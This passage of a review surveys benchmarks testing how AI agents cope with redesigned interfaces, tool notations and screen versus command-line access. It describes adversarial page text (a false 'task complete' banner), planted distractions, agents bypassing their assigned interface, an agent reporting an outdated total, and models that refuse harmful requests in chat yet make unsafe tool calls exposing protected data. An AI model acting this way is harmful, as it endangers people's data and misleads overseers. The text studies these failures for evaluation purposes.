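A drop after a structural edit can mean that the agent keeps following an old plan, or just that the new task is harder. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) deliberately make tasks both more varied and harder. TASTE starts with a sequence of tools, whereas benchmark authors usually write a customer's story first and then work out which tools it needs. A simple statistical model proposes the sequences, choosing each tool based on the previous two, and a language model judges whether each sequence is plausible. After the statistical model was trained on these judgments, 86.7% of its proposals passed, compared with 6.7% for tools drawn at random.

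TASTE then groups similar sequences, picks one from each group and has a language model write a request and database records to match it. A task counts as valid only if an agent given partial hints solves it. Finally, another model makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative, and adds decoys such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The resulting tasks, called τᶜ-bench, cover the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82% to 56% in airline, from 87% to 55% in retail and from 94% to 61% in telecom. Keren and colleagues argue that high scores on the older benchmark often reflect saturation. The drop doesn't show that unfamiliar tool sequences caused the failures, because the requests, customers and databases changed too.

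A second experiment comes closer to isolating a cause by comparing a plain and a harder version of each task that require the same sequence of tools. The relative drop in success on the harder version was 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote it and 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did. A large drop is therefore possible even when the required tool sequence stays the same, and its size depends on which model writes the harder version.

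Even keeping the amount of work fixed doesn't completely isolate structure. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) built small tasks that always take eight successful operations and varied the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of prerequisites. Changing the depth also changes how many orders the agent can do the operations in, from 40,320 at depth 1 to one at depth 8.

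Two graphs that both have eight operations and depth 2 can also differ in how many orders work. With four separate chains of two operations, 2,520 of the 40,320 possible orders work, so an agent that picks an order at random succeeds with probability 1/16. With two layers of four, where each operation in the second layer needs all of the first, only 576 orders work and the probability is 1/70.

The main results come from 393,216 runs by simple programs with known weaknesses. The program that ignored prerequisites failed on deeper tasks, but depth hardly affected programs that followed them. A program that checked only one option before guessing failed when each step offered more options, while one that looked up the right option in an index solved every task. How much harder a structural change makes a task therefore depends on how the agent works.

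Anand and colleagues have little evidence about language models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters completed none of 256 tasks, so we can't tell from its results which factors matter. In another test, GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 tasks, and its success rate was 50 percentage points higher when there were more options. The researchers don't interpret that surprising difference, because the sample was tiny and the design couldn't separate single factors from some of their combinations.

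Their programs suggest two checks for a tester. A program that follows the rules perfectly should solve both versions of the task, and the edit shouldn't hide information that any agent would need. In one variant, the values that determined the right choice changed at random after every step, but the agent saw only the first set. With four options per step, even a perfect agent would have to guess at seven of the eight steps, so it would finish the task with probability 4⁻⁷, or about 0.006%.

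If the tester can train agents, the clearest way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to train one on each structure and test both on both. Suppose one shop agent learns to check the order first, and another learns to open a request first (illustrative numbers):

| Training | Tested with check first | Tested with request first |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | 90% | 60% |
| Request first | 80% | 85% |

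The check-first agent scores 30 points lower on the reversed shop, but only partly because the shop is unfamiliar. The reversed shop is also harder, with scores averaging 12.5 points lower across both agents (72.5% against 85%). The other 17.5 points reflect unfamiliarity, since the agents average 87.5% on the structure they trained on and 70% on the one they didn't.

The study by Lv and colleagues allows only a rough version of this comparison. When the dependencies were reversed, the original model, which had none of this training, kept 69% of its clean accuracy, while both trained agents kept about 48%. The trained agents probably lost some of their accuracy because they had learned the old order. But the original model solved only 29.3% of the clean tasks, and if those were mostly the short ones, the reversal may have added much less difficulty for it than for the trained agents.

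## Changing the look and content of apps used through a screen

An agent can also cancel W1042 through the shop's website, as a person would, instead of calling `find_order` and `cancel_order`. It opens the list of orders, finds the right row, clicks a button, picks a reason and confirms. A redesign of the site can make the agent fail even if the database and the shop's rules stay the same.

The effect of a redesign depends on what the agent receives. Some agents get only a screenshot. Others get the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and similar software, and some get both. Part of the tree might look like this:

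```
[41] row "W1042  pending"
[42]     button "Cancel order"
```

An agent with the tree can ask to click element 42, while one with only the screenshot has to find the button in the image and click at its coordinates.

| Edit to the order page | Effect on the screenshot | Effect on the text tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dark theme | New colours | Usually none |
| Decorative font | New letter shapes, perhaps new line breaks | Usually none |
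| Button moved to the other side of the row | New position | None, or a new order of elements |
| Visible label changed to "Call off order" | New text | New text, unless a hidden label overrides it |
| Hidden label changed | None | New text |
| Interface translated into German | New text, often longer | New text |
| 200 more orders in the list | W1042 may be off the screen | A longer tree |
| Drop-down menu built from different page elements | Perhaps none | New element types |
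| Orders moved to a page under "My account" | An extra page | An extra page |

Edits that change only one channel help a tester find out which channel an agent depends on. If a dark theme makes an agent that receives both channels perform worse, the agent must be using the screenshot. Longer lists and extra pages add scrolling or clicks, so they make the task longer as well as less familiar. After a translation, the verifier should compare the reason's internal code, because the words "no longer needed" won't appear on the page.

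### Eight versions of six apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps for tests of this kind: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a code editor and a shop. Editable text files hold each app's colours, fonts, labels and data, so a tester can change one setting without changing the app's code. A calendar field's visible hint and hidden label, for example, have separate settings. Every run starts from a fresh copy of these files.

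The fifteen tasks take only a few steps each, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or removing a saved place from the map. The reward depends on the full state of the apps:

r = 1 if sₜ = s_target, and 0 otherwise

An agent that adds the milk but also deletes a calendar event therefore fails.

Ullrich and colleagues ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total. They used eight versions of the apps, including the default, and applied each edit to all six apps at once. Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, had an average success rate of 63% in the version of the apps where it did best and 4% where it did worst, with some tasks excluded. The table gives average success over all the tasks for five of the models. UI-TARS, a model specialised for operating screens, received only screenshots, and the others also received the text tree.

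| Version | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 78% | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 42% | 29% | 5% |
| Brush-script font | 76% | 84% | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| German | 82% | 79% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| Long descriptions | 78% | 82% | 19% | 12% | 14% |
| Misleading descriptions | 75% | 79% | 23% | 7% | 23% |
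| Adversarial descriptions | 75% | 81% | 23% | 2% | 10% |

The edits had little effect on the two commercial models' scores. GPT-4o scored higher in every edited version than in the default, and Claude's largest drop was 6 points. The text tree probably reduced the effect of some of the edits. In another test with three to-do tasks, GPT-4o with the tree succeeded in every font, colour scheme and language. With screenshots alone it failed in all of them, including the default, so that test can't show whether the edits affected its reading of the screen. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

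UI-TARS fell from 41% to 5% under the dark theme, which Ullrich and colleagues tentatively attribute to lower contrast. Their own test of screen sizes counts against contrast as the whole explanation:

| Screen size | Default | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The dark theme did almost no harm on the two smaller screens, where the colours were presumably the same. The combination of dark colours and a large screenshot seems to have caused the collapse. A tester who used only the largest screen would have concluded that UI-TARS can't handle dark themes, so the test description should include the screen size.

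Under the dark theme, UI-TARS also opened an app irrelevant to the task at a rate of 50%, up from 5%, and its average number of repeated action loops rose from 1.2 to 2.2. Its invalid actions fell from 2.12 per run to 0.71, but this may not be an improvement. One of its most common invalid actions was `finished()`, a command that the test environment didn't accept, so the number may have fallen because the agent less often reached the point of declaring success.

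How strange an edit looks to a person doesn't predict its effect. The brush-script font didn't hurt UI-TARS's performance, but the agent's success rate in the to-do test fell from 100% to 33% with Roboto, one of the most popular fonts on the web. That test had only three tasks, so the result needs repeating. Misleading text didn't always hurt performance either. Qwen2.5-VL opened the requested page in 6% of default runs and in every run with misleading descriptions, a gain that Ullrich and colleagues don't explain.

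### Unsolved tasks and untrue text

Kimi-VL's range of 63% to 4% excludes the tasks it never solved in any version. With those tasks included, the range is 29% to 2%. Excluding them is reasonable because a task that an agent always fails can't show a drop and only dilutes the average, but it also hides how little the agent could do. If all tasks count equally, the two ranges imply that Kimi-VL ever solved only about seven of the fifteen tasks.

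The exclusion more than doubles the gap between the best and worst versions, from 27 points to 59, while the ratio between them stays at roughly 15 to 1. The filtered averages for two agents may also cover different tasks. Publishing both averages, with a list of the excluded tasks, would avoid these problems. Both gaps are measured from the best version, not from the clean baseline. Kimi-VL scored 21% in the default version, so its largest drop over all the tasks was 19 points.

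The edits behind that drop can mislead the agent, unlike a new theme. Misleading descriptions add false information, and the adversarial text included a banner stating that the task was already complete. A dark theme leaves all the information on the page, and so does a competent German translation, though the agent then has to match an English request to German labels. The misleading edits don't change the correct final state, but the agent has to work out which information is true, which would make the task harder for a person too. The size of the drop in these versions therefore depends on how well the agent resists deception as well as how well it tolerates change.

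*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases in its toolkit for testing agents that operate phones and computers. The safety tests contain distractions planted by an app's provider (such as a pop-up that urges the user not to miss out), natural problems such as a lost network connection, and deliberate attacks. A separate robustness set applies ten kinds of disturbance to images and text. A tester still has to check each edit in the robustness set, because the paper's definition of a text disturbance allows it to alter the user's original intent.

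False text also makes a page longer, which can push a button off the screen. UI-TARS did slightly worse with long descriptions than with misleading or adversarial ones, so for that model the extra text may have mattered more than its content. Kimi-VL did worse with the misleading or adversarial descriptions. To separate the effects of length and content in the shop, a tester could compare a version that has a false notice saying W1042 is already cancelled with one that has an equally long notice about delivery times.

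### Skills learned before a redesign

Some agents save procedures that have worked, such as a short program that filters orders by status, and reuse them in later tasks. After a redesign, the procedure may still suit the task but no longer run. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, study this with 355 tasks on three web systems that they host themselves: GitLab for software projects, Magento for running online shops and WordPress for publishing. The agents learn their skills in an old version of each site and then face three kinds of shift:

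- A contextual shift moves the agent to a new version, such as from Magento 1.9.3 to 2.4.6. For WordPress, only the theme changes.
- A perceptual shift alters spacing, contrast and button styles, along with the hidden attributes and tags that programs use to find elements. A fixed random seed ensures that the same task gets the same edits in every run.
- An execution shift covers the page with a pop-up that blocks every click until the agent closes it.

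The perceptual and execution shifts are each applied to both the old and the new version. Together with the two unedited versions, this makes six conditions. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six. The table gives success rates for four ways of learning skills, averaged over the three sites and three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

| Method and form of skill | Old version | Old, perceptual | Old, execution | New version | New, perceptual | New, execution |
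|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, written workflows | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 16.9% |
| ASI, Python programs | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver, browser functions | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| WALT, structured tools | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 19.1% |

Compared with the old version, the pop-up lowered success by an average of 24 points, the new version by 11, and the perceptual edits by 5. The pop-up is closer to a runtime fault than to a redesign, and it appeared only once per run.

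Most of the agents rarely used their learned skills, so their lower success doesn't show that the skills broke. In the new version, ASI agents made 0.10 skill calls per task without the pop-up and 0.05 with it, yet the pop-up lowered their success by 26 points. Skills called so rarely can't have directly caused most of that loss. Chen and colleagues didn't test an agent without learned skills, which would have shown how much the same changes hurt any agent.

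SkillWeaver's results fit the broken-skill explanation better. Its agents called skills more than once per task on average. In the new version, they kept only 51% of their original success rate, compared with 78% to 88% for the other methods. Even this comparison is rough, because each method runs on its own agent software.

The new version of a site may also be easier or harder to use. On Magento with GPT-5 mini, AWM's success rate rose from 32% in the old version to 49% in the new one. Chen and colleagues had ASI learn fresh skills in the new Magento, but these did no better than the old skills under the perceptual shift (35.1% against 36.8%) or the execution shift (14.9% against 16.7%). The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, which would make each gap two tasks. The study doesn't report the same comparison in the unedited new version, where fresh skills would have had the best chance to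 help.

Chen and colleagues examined logs from Magento tasks that ASI with GPT-5 mini solved before a shift and failed after it. The agent ran out of steps in 26 of the 29 tasks it failed with the pop-up and 9 of the 10 it failed with perceptual edits, but only 6 of the 13 it failed with the new version. In one run with the pop-up, the agent noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the window. In another task, the agent had originally opened the list of orders to add up five payments, but in the new version it skipped that step and reported an outdated total.

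In one of the perceptual failures, a status filter that had been a selection menu appeared to the agent as a table header, and the agent's attempts to select from it kept failing. The task was still solvable, but changing a control's type goes further than changing its style, so testers should report the two separately.

Agents can recover some of the loss without new skills by checking the page before they act. Chen and colleagues propose a method in which the model suggests two actions, a program checks whether each target is visible, enabled and not covered, and the model then chooses between them. With GPT-5 mini and the same ASI skills, this raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came with the pop-up in the old version.

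### Hiding the button

A screen agent may have learned that the confirm button is usually at the bottom right, and click there without looking for it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-ScanKit*, test for this by editing the screenshot around the correct target. Masking paints the target black. Editing fills its area with colours from the neighbouring pixels, so that the button seems never to have been there. Zooming crops the screenshot to the quarter that contains the target. For each edit P, they measure the loss in accuracy:

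Δ_P = E[ Acc(π(s, g)) − Acc(π(P(s), g)) ]

Here s is the screenshot, g is the user's goal, π is the agent, and E is the average over goals and screens.

A small Δ_P is a good sign after zooming, because the agent found the button without the rest of the layout, but a bad sign after masking or editing, because the agent still located a button it could not see. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 open models on five benchmarks, with edits to the instructions as well, and conclude that memorisation often outweighs reasoning.

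Hiding the target changes the correct response, so it isn't a meaning-preserving shift. If the tester erases "Cancel order" from the screenshot, the agent no longer has evidence that clicking that spot will cancel order W1042. It should look elsewhere on the page or report that it can't find the button, but under the original answer key, a click on the old coordinates still counts as correct. Averaging scores from this test and a dark-theme test would make no sense, because a drop in score is good when the target is hidden and bad when only the theme changes. If the agent also receives the text tree, the tester has to remove the button there too.

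A high score after masking doesn't prove memorisation either. The black rectangle shows that something was there, and an agent might infer what it was from the surrounding buttons. Editing removes the rectangle, so comparing the masked and edited results would help show whether the agent relied on that clue. Zooming can remove too much context. If the order number is on the left of the row and the button is on the right, the crop may show several identical buttons without showing which one belongs to order W1042.

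Wu and colleagues report that the 22 agents they tested rely heavily on complete visual input, which seems to contradict the finding about memorisation. However, the two studies cover different sets of agents and edits, and a drop in performance after part of the image is removed can mean that the agent was using that part. The drop counts as fragility only if the remaining image still contained enough information to act on.

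A tester can check for memorised positions without hiding anything. In the shop, the tester could move "Cancel order" to the other side of the row and put a harmless button, such as "Print order", in its old place. The goal state stays the same, and the click log shows whether the agent clicked the old position.

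## Matching a shift across text, command-line and screen interfaces

Suppose the shop renames its cancellation function everywhere on the same day. The tool `cancel_order` becomes `end_order`, the terminal command `shop cancel-order` becomes `shop end-order`, and the website's "Cancel order" button becomes "End order". A tester might then ask which interface makes the new name hardest for an agent to handle. The answer means little unless the three edits are the same shift, and there are at least four standards for deciding that:

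- The goal, starting state and verifier are the same.
- The agent can carry out the same actions through each interface.
- The agent has the same information about what each action does.
- The edits lower a reference agent's success rate by the same amount.

These standards can disagree. The three renamings clearly meet only the first.

| | Renamed tool | Renamed command | Relabelled button |
|---|---|---|---|
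| Goal | W1042 cancelled | W1042 cancelled | W1042 cancelled |
| Steps needed | One call | One command | Click, choose a reason, confirm |
| What explains the new name | A description in the prompt | A help page, if the agent opens it | The label and its surroundings |
| Reference agent's drop (illustrative) | 2 points | 5 points | 15 points |

The extra clicks matter less if the tester counts "cancel this order for this reason" as one action, however many steps it takes. Matching the information available to the agent is harder. An agent can read in the prompt that `end_order` cancels an order, but the "End order" button has no such description. The tester could print the tool's description beside the button, but then the page would look less like a real shop. However, the button hasn't moved, so an agent that remembers its position still clicks the right place, while an agent that uses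 the old tool name gets an error.

Adjusting the edits until they have equal effects would remove the difference the tester set out to measure. For example, the button edit might lower the reference agent's score by 15 points and the tool edit by 2. If the tester then made the tool's name more obscure until that edit also lowered the score by 15 points, the two interfaces would seem equally fragile only because of that adjustment. Edits with equal effects can still help compare a second agent with the reference agent, for instance to see whether it is relatively better with screens.

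It is usually best to match the goal, actions and information as closely as possible, list the remaining differences, and let the shift's effect vary. Each interface also needs its own run without the shift, because the agent may already do worse on the website, and unequal baselines make the drops in performance harder to compare.

### Two notations for the same actions

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, matched the available actions almost exactly. They compared command-line notation with the notation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which services publish named tools with structured arguments. Their method, MICA (Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis), starts from a shared action contract. At each step, the contract lists the available operations, their arguments, the values allowed in the current state and the instruction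 that the environment will finally receive. Software then presents the contract to the agent in one notation or the other. In the shop, the same action would look like this:

```
shared action:  cancel(order = "W1042", reason = "no longer needed")

MCP style:      {"name": "shop__cancel",
                 "arguments": {"order": "W1042", "reason": "no longer needed"}}

command style:  shop cancel --order W1042 --reason 'no longer needed'
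```

A decoder turns whatever the agent writes back into the shared action. From there, both versions go through the same validator and the same environment. To check that the notations are equivalent, Shi and colleagues write an action a in each one, decode it and confirm that nothing has changed:

D_MCP(Render_MCP(a)) ≡ a ≡ D_CLI(Render_CLI(a))

Render writes the action in a given notation, D decodes it, and CLI stands for command-line interface. A tester can run the same check on the shop before testing any model. This would catch, for example, a command parser that shortens "no longer needed" to "no".

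This control makes the command line much more limited than a real one. The agent writes one approved command at a time and can't combine commands or look through files, so the results may not carry over to an agent with a full terminal.

Six models attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 100 in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The table gives the success rate for ALFWorld and the average score out of 100 for the other two.

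| Model | ALFWorld: command | ALFWorld: MCP | WebShop: command | WebShop: MCP | ScienceWorld: command | ScienceWorld: MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
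| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

Neither notation is better overall. Qwen3-14B did 36.6 points worse with MCP on ALFWorld but somewhat better with it on WebShop. The ALFWorld gap is unusually large, since the two notations differ by less than 11 points in each of the other 17 comparisons.

Badly written tool calls don't readily explain that gap, because 22.6% of Qwen3-14B's attempted actions on ALFWorld failed with each notation. With MCP, the model made about 57 calls per task instead of 47, which suggests that many of its valid actions didn't bring it closer to the goal.

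### Presentation, realization and feedback

Shi and colleagues divide an interface into three parts, I = (Φ, R, Ψ). Presentation (Φ) is how the agent sees the available actions. Realization (R) is the form the agent must write an action in and the decoder that reads it. Feedback (Ψ) is how the agent receives results and errors. In the shop, a tester could list the actions as MCP tools, require a typed command in reply, and return the result in either style.

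Each of the three parts has two possible forms, which makes eight combinations. The researchers saved 338 situations from the three environments and gave the model each situation eight times under each combination. To estimate the effect of one part, they averaged the difference it made over the four combinations of the other two parts.

Realization had some of the largest effects. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, switching only the realization from MCP to commands raised the share of unreadable responses from 1% to 87% when the actions were listed as MCP tools, and from 0% to 89% when they were listed as commands. A mismatch between the style of the list and the style of the reply therefore can't fully explain the problem. In ordinary runs, only 5.7% of the same model's command-style attempts on ALFWorld failed for any reason. The probes used selected situations and a sampling temperature of 0.6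 instead of zero, and either difference may have contributed to the higher rates.

Shi and colleagues also tested a repair method called DART with Gemini-2.5-Flash. After certain failures, the model first picks an action in a neutral notation and then writes it in the required one. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of environment and notation. They attribute the gains to separating the choice of action from writing it in the required notation. But the prompt has the model choose an action again, so part of the gain may come from a better second choice.

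### How often would two identical runs differ?

Shi and colleagues compared MCP and command-line runs of the same task step by step and found that 1,889 of the 2,004 pairs (94.3%) diverged. A pair counts as divergent if, at any step, the two runs differ in the action the agent proposes, the stage at which it fails, the outcome or how it recovers. Most divergences began with a different choice of action, usually early in the run.

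The study doesn't report how often two runs diverge when both use the same notation, so the 94.3% figure has no noise floor to compare against. The runs used temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but hosted models can still answer identical requests differently. The criterion also counts small differences as divergence, such as a slightly different search query. In one published pair, the agents picked differently described orange seeds and both completed the task. The 94.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often the notation changed the course of a run, and it doesn't measure harm.

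A tester can estimate the floor by running the same interface twice. The tester can also change something trivial, such as the indentation of the tool list, because almost any edit to a prompt can alter a model's next word. If, for illustration, 60% of pairs diverged after a change of indentation, the 94.3% figure would be much less impressive.

In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent plan and another act, with both reporting what they saw in the same view of a puzzle. As a baseline for random variation, they also questioned each agent repeatedly about 300 fixed views and measured how often it contradicted itself. When Claude Opus 5 played both roles, the two agents disagreed 22.8 percentage points more often than this baseline, so random variation can't account for all of the disagreement.

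### Equal goals without equal capabilities

Matching a shift becomes harder when one agent types commands and the other clicks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, built 440 desktop tasks across 18 applications, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and a diagram tool. Each task had the same instruction, starting state and verifier for both kinds of agent. The researchers rewrote instructions that described where to click, and removed tasks that made no sense in one of the interfaces.

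The screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command agents used CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands, or "skills", for each application. They could also explore with the terminal, but they were not allowed to edit a project file directly or write a program to do so. Without that restriction, the test would partly have measured general programming ability.

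| Model | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The study's main comparison is between the best screen agent, which scored 59.1%, and the best agent using the original commands, which scored 48.2%, but these agents use different models. For the three models tested with both interfaces, the screen's advantage was much larger, between 24 and 35 percentage points. The harness also differed, since the command agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding tools.

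Much of the gap arose because the commands couldn't do everything that the screen interface could. In a task that required adding four chapter labels to an audio project, the screen agents used the program's label menu, but the available commands didn't reliably create labels in the saved project. Command-line agents did better at making a four-page diagram because they could create pages and shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps. In both tasks, the two kinds of agent had the same starting file and verifier but different available actions.

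To see how much this mattered, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the commands' code with the verifiers' code. It judged that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' individual checks. This probably understates what the commands could do, because GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% of tasks with them, and passing a task requires passing every check in it. The model then added or fixed commands until they covered all the checks, which raised its success rate to 69.3%.

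That figure shows how much the missing commands had hurt performance, but it isn't a fair score for command agents. The repairs used the verifiers' code, so they drew on knowledge of what the tests check. The screen agents got no comparable help with their controls. In a separate test on 176 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for the screen, and its success rate went from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task.

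Even with the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 failed about 31% of the tasks, and it did slightly worse on documents and spreadsheets than before the repairs. An agent can still fail to find a command or use it incorrectly.

The same problem could easily arise in the shop. If `shop cancel-order` has no option for a reason, no agent can satisfy a verifier that requires the reason "no longer needed". The tester should write one correct solution for each interface and run it by hand in both the clean and shifted versions. If a solution fails, the agent did not cause the drop for that interface.

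### Text and pixels

A list of page elements and a screenshot can hold the same information but differ greatly in how hard they are to use. Xu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, using a simulated phone with Chinese-language apps. In their agent, a screen reader (a small vision-language model) turns each screenshot into a list of elements, and a separate language model chooses what to tap. In text runs, the language model received a correct list directly. This list contained only what was visible on the screen, so the text version didn't reveal hidden details.

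The model that chose the actions had been trained only on text. On 348 new task instances, averaged over two training runs, it succeeded on 87.5% with the correct list and 43.0% with screenshots. The gap is this large partly because Xu and Wang chose a small screenshot reader that lowered a scripted agent's success by at least 15 points, so that there would be a gap to study. With a reader twice as large and full-size screenshots, the gap was still 38.6 points.

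The reader's lists contained mistakes, mostly missing elements, and put elements in a different order from the correct lists. Xu and Wang simulated the two problems separately, using an earlier version of the agent. The changed order alone lowered success by 21.8 points, and the mistakes alone lowered it by 47.0. Together they lowered it by about 52 points, well below the sum of 69. A tester who measured only one problem would therefore be misled about how much fixing it would help.

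The order effect also matters for tests that never use a screenshot. If a tester gives one agent an accessibility tree and another a list sorted from top to bottom, the results may differ even if both inputs contain the same elements.

Testers can't imitate a screen just by adding random errors to text. When the reader misread an element in one run, it misread the same element in another run 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if the errors had been independent. If a reader always misses the "Cancel order" button, the agent fails every cancellation task, whereas random errors at the same overall rate would hide the button only occasionally. Xu and Wang found that simulated errors were less accurate than a second set of real screenshot runs at predicting which tasks would fail.

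They then trained the reader on 2,004 screenshots paired with correct lists and left the other model unchanged. Success on screenshots rose to 80.9%, so most of the original loss came from reading the screen. Some of this improvement depended on familiar screens, since a simple program that looked up the correct list for any exactly repeated screenshot, and otherwise sorted the original reader's output, reached 69.4%. On two apps absent from its training, the reader made fewer mistakes, but task success didn't measurably improve.

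Switching from screenshots to text can also change which model looks better. In the planning study by Li and colleagues, the agents saw grid puzzles either as screenshots or as structured text. With screenshots, two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed about the state of the puzzle in 26.5% of comparisons, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed in 41.6%. With text, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, making GPT-5.6 Sol the more consistent model. These disagreement rates aren't error rates, since both copies can make the same mistake.

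### Taking the screenshot away

Removing the screenshot or the text list from an agent that receives both may show what that input contributes. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed screenshots from agents that complete psychology experiments in a web browser. It used four experiments, two with images that the page's text didn't describe and two presented entirely in words. If the agents needed screenshots mainly to see the images, only their scores on the two experiments with images should have fallen sharply.

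| Experiment | Material | Fall in score without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the direction of moving dots | images | 53% |
| Recognizing pictures seen earlier | images | 43% |
| Spotting fraudulent emails | text | 49% |
| Moral dilemmas | text | 31%, not statistically significant |

These are proportional falls in a combined score for completion, accuracy and resemblance to human behaviour. The email result is the most informative because the agents still had the full text of every email, yet lost about half of their score. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the agents use screenshots for general orientation on the page, such as seeing where they are in the experiment.

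The largest fall is also hard to interpret. The agents received only one screenshot per step, and a single screenshot can't show which way dots are moving. They lacked this information in both conditions, so something other than the motion must explain the loss.

So in the shop example, a drop in performance after removing screenshots wouldn't prove that the agent had been reading the button's label from the image. A more precise test would blur only the label in the screenshot and leave the text list unchanged. If the agent still cancelled W1042, the text would have been enough for that step.

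### When the harness matters more than the interface

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of running agents with MCP and with a command line. The study used one software task, which included finding an issue in an online code repository, applying a supplied fix and submitting it for review. It tested five language models in seven harnesses, though not in every combination. Five harnesses supported MCP, and two offered only a command line.

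Neither MCP nor the command line was consistently cheaper. In 13 matched pairs, the MCP run cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command-line run. The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With MCP switched off everywhere, the other five harnesses cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two simple ones. One model with 27 billion parameters completed the task in every harness, but its cost varied by a factor of 139.

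These differences are in cost, not success, and they come from a single task that most configurations attempted only once. They still show why a tester shouldn't attribute a difference to the interface when the harness also changed.

The study also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. An agent with MCP tools may open the terminal and type a command instead. Alier Forment and colleagues therefore used separate login details for the two routes, so that any attempt to switch would visibly fail, and recorded every tool the agent called. In the shop, we learn little from testing the website if the agent can call `cancel_order` in the background.

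A configuration error nearly distorted the results. One harness sent the name of a credential instead of its value, so the repository service refused every MCP request. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message indicated the cause. Correcting the error lowered the measured share of MCP spending that produced no completed work from more than 40% to 12.9%.

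Success rates can depend on the harness too, as Wang and Sang's adapter swap showed. Using one harness for every interface only partly solves this, because a harness designed for terminals may handle long series of screenshots badly. Choosing the best harness for each interface makes the harness part of the difference being measured. If resources allow, testers should repeat the comparison with a second harness to see whether the ranking of the interfaces changes.

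### Do refusals in chat carry over to tools?

The interface can also affect whether an agent acts when it shouldn't. Suppose someone asks the shop's model for another customer's home address. The model declines in an ordinary chat, but it might look up the address if it has a tool for searching customer records.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions: a plain chat message, one with tools available, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. The design builds on *Mind the GAP*, an earlier 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira. Gupta, Saha and colleagues used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected medical data or left out a required approval.

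Their main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

divergence = refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all refused requests

The table gives the results without extra pressure. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the model made an unsafe call when it had not refused in chat. This keeps a model from looking worse just because it refuses less often in chat.

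| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat was some indication of safer behaviour with tools, but a weak one for Qwen3-14B. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. This low rate is less reassuring than it seems, because the model was also reluctant to use tools for harmless requests.

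Compared with a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), one with explicit safety reminders reduced Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%. Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%. A chat test and a tool test therefore need the same safety instructions.

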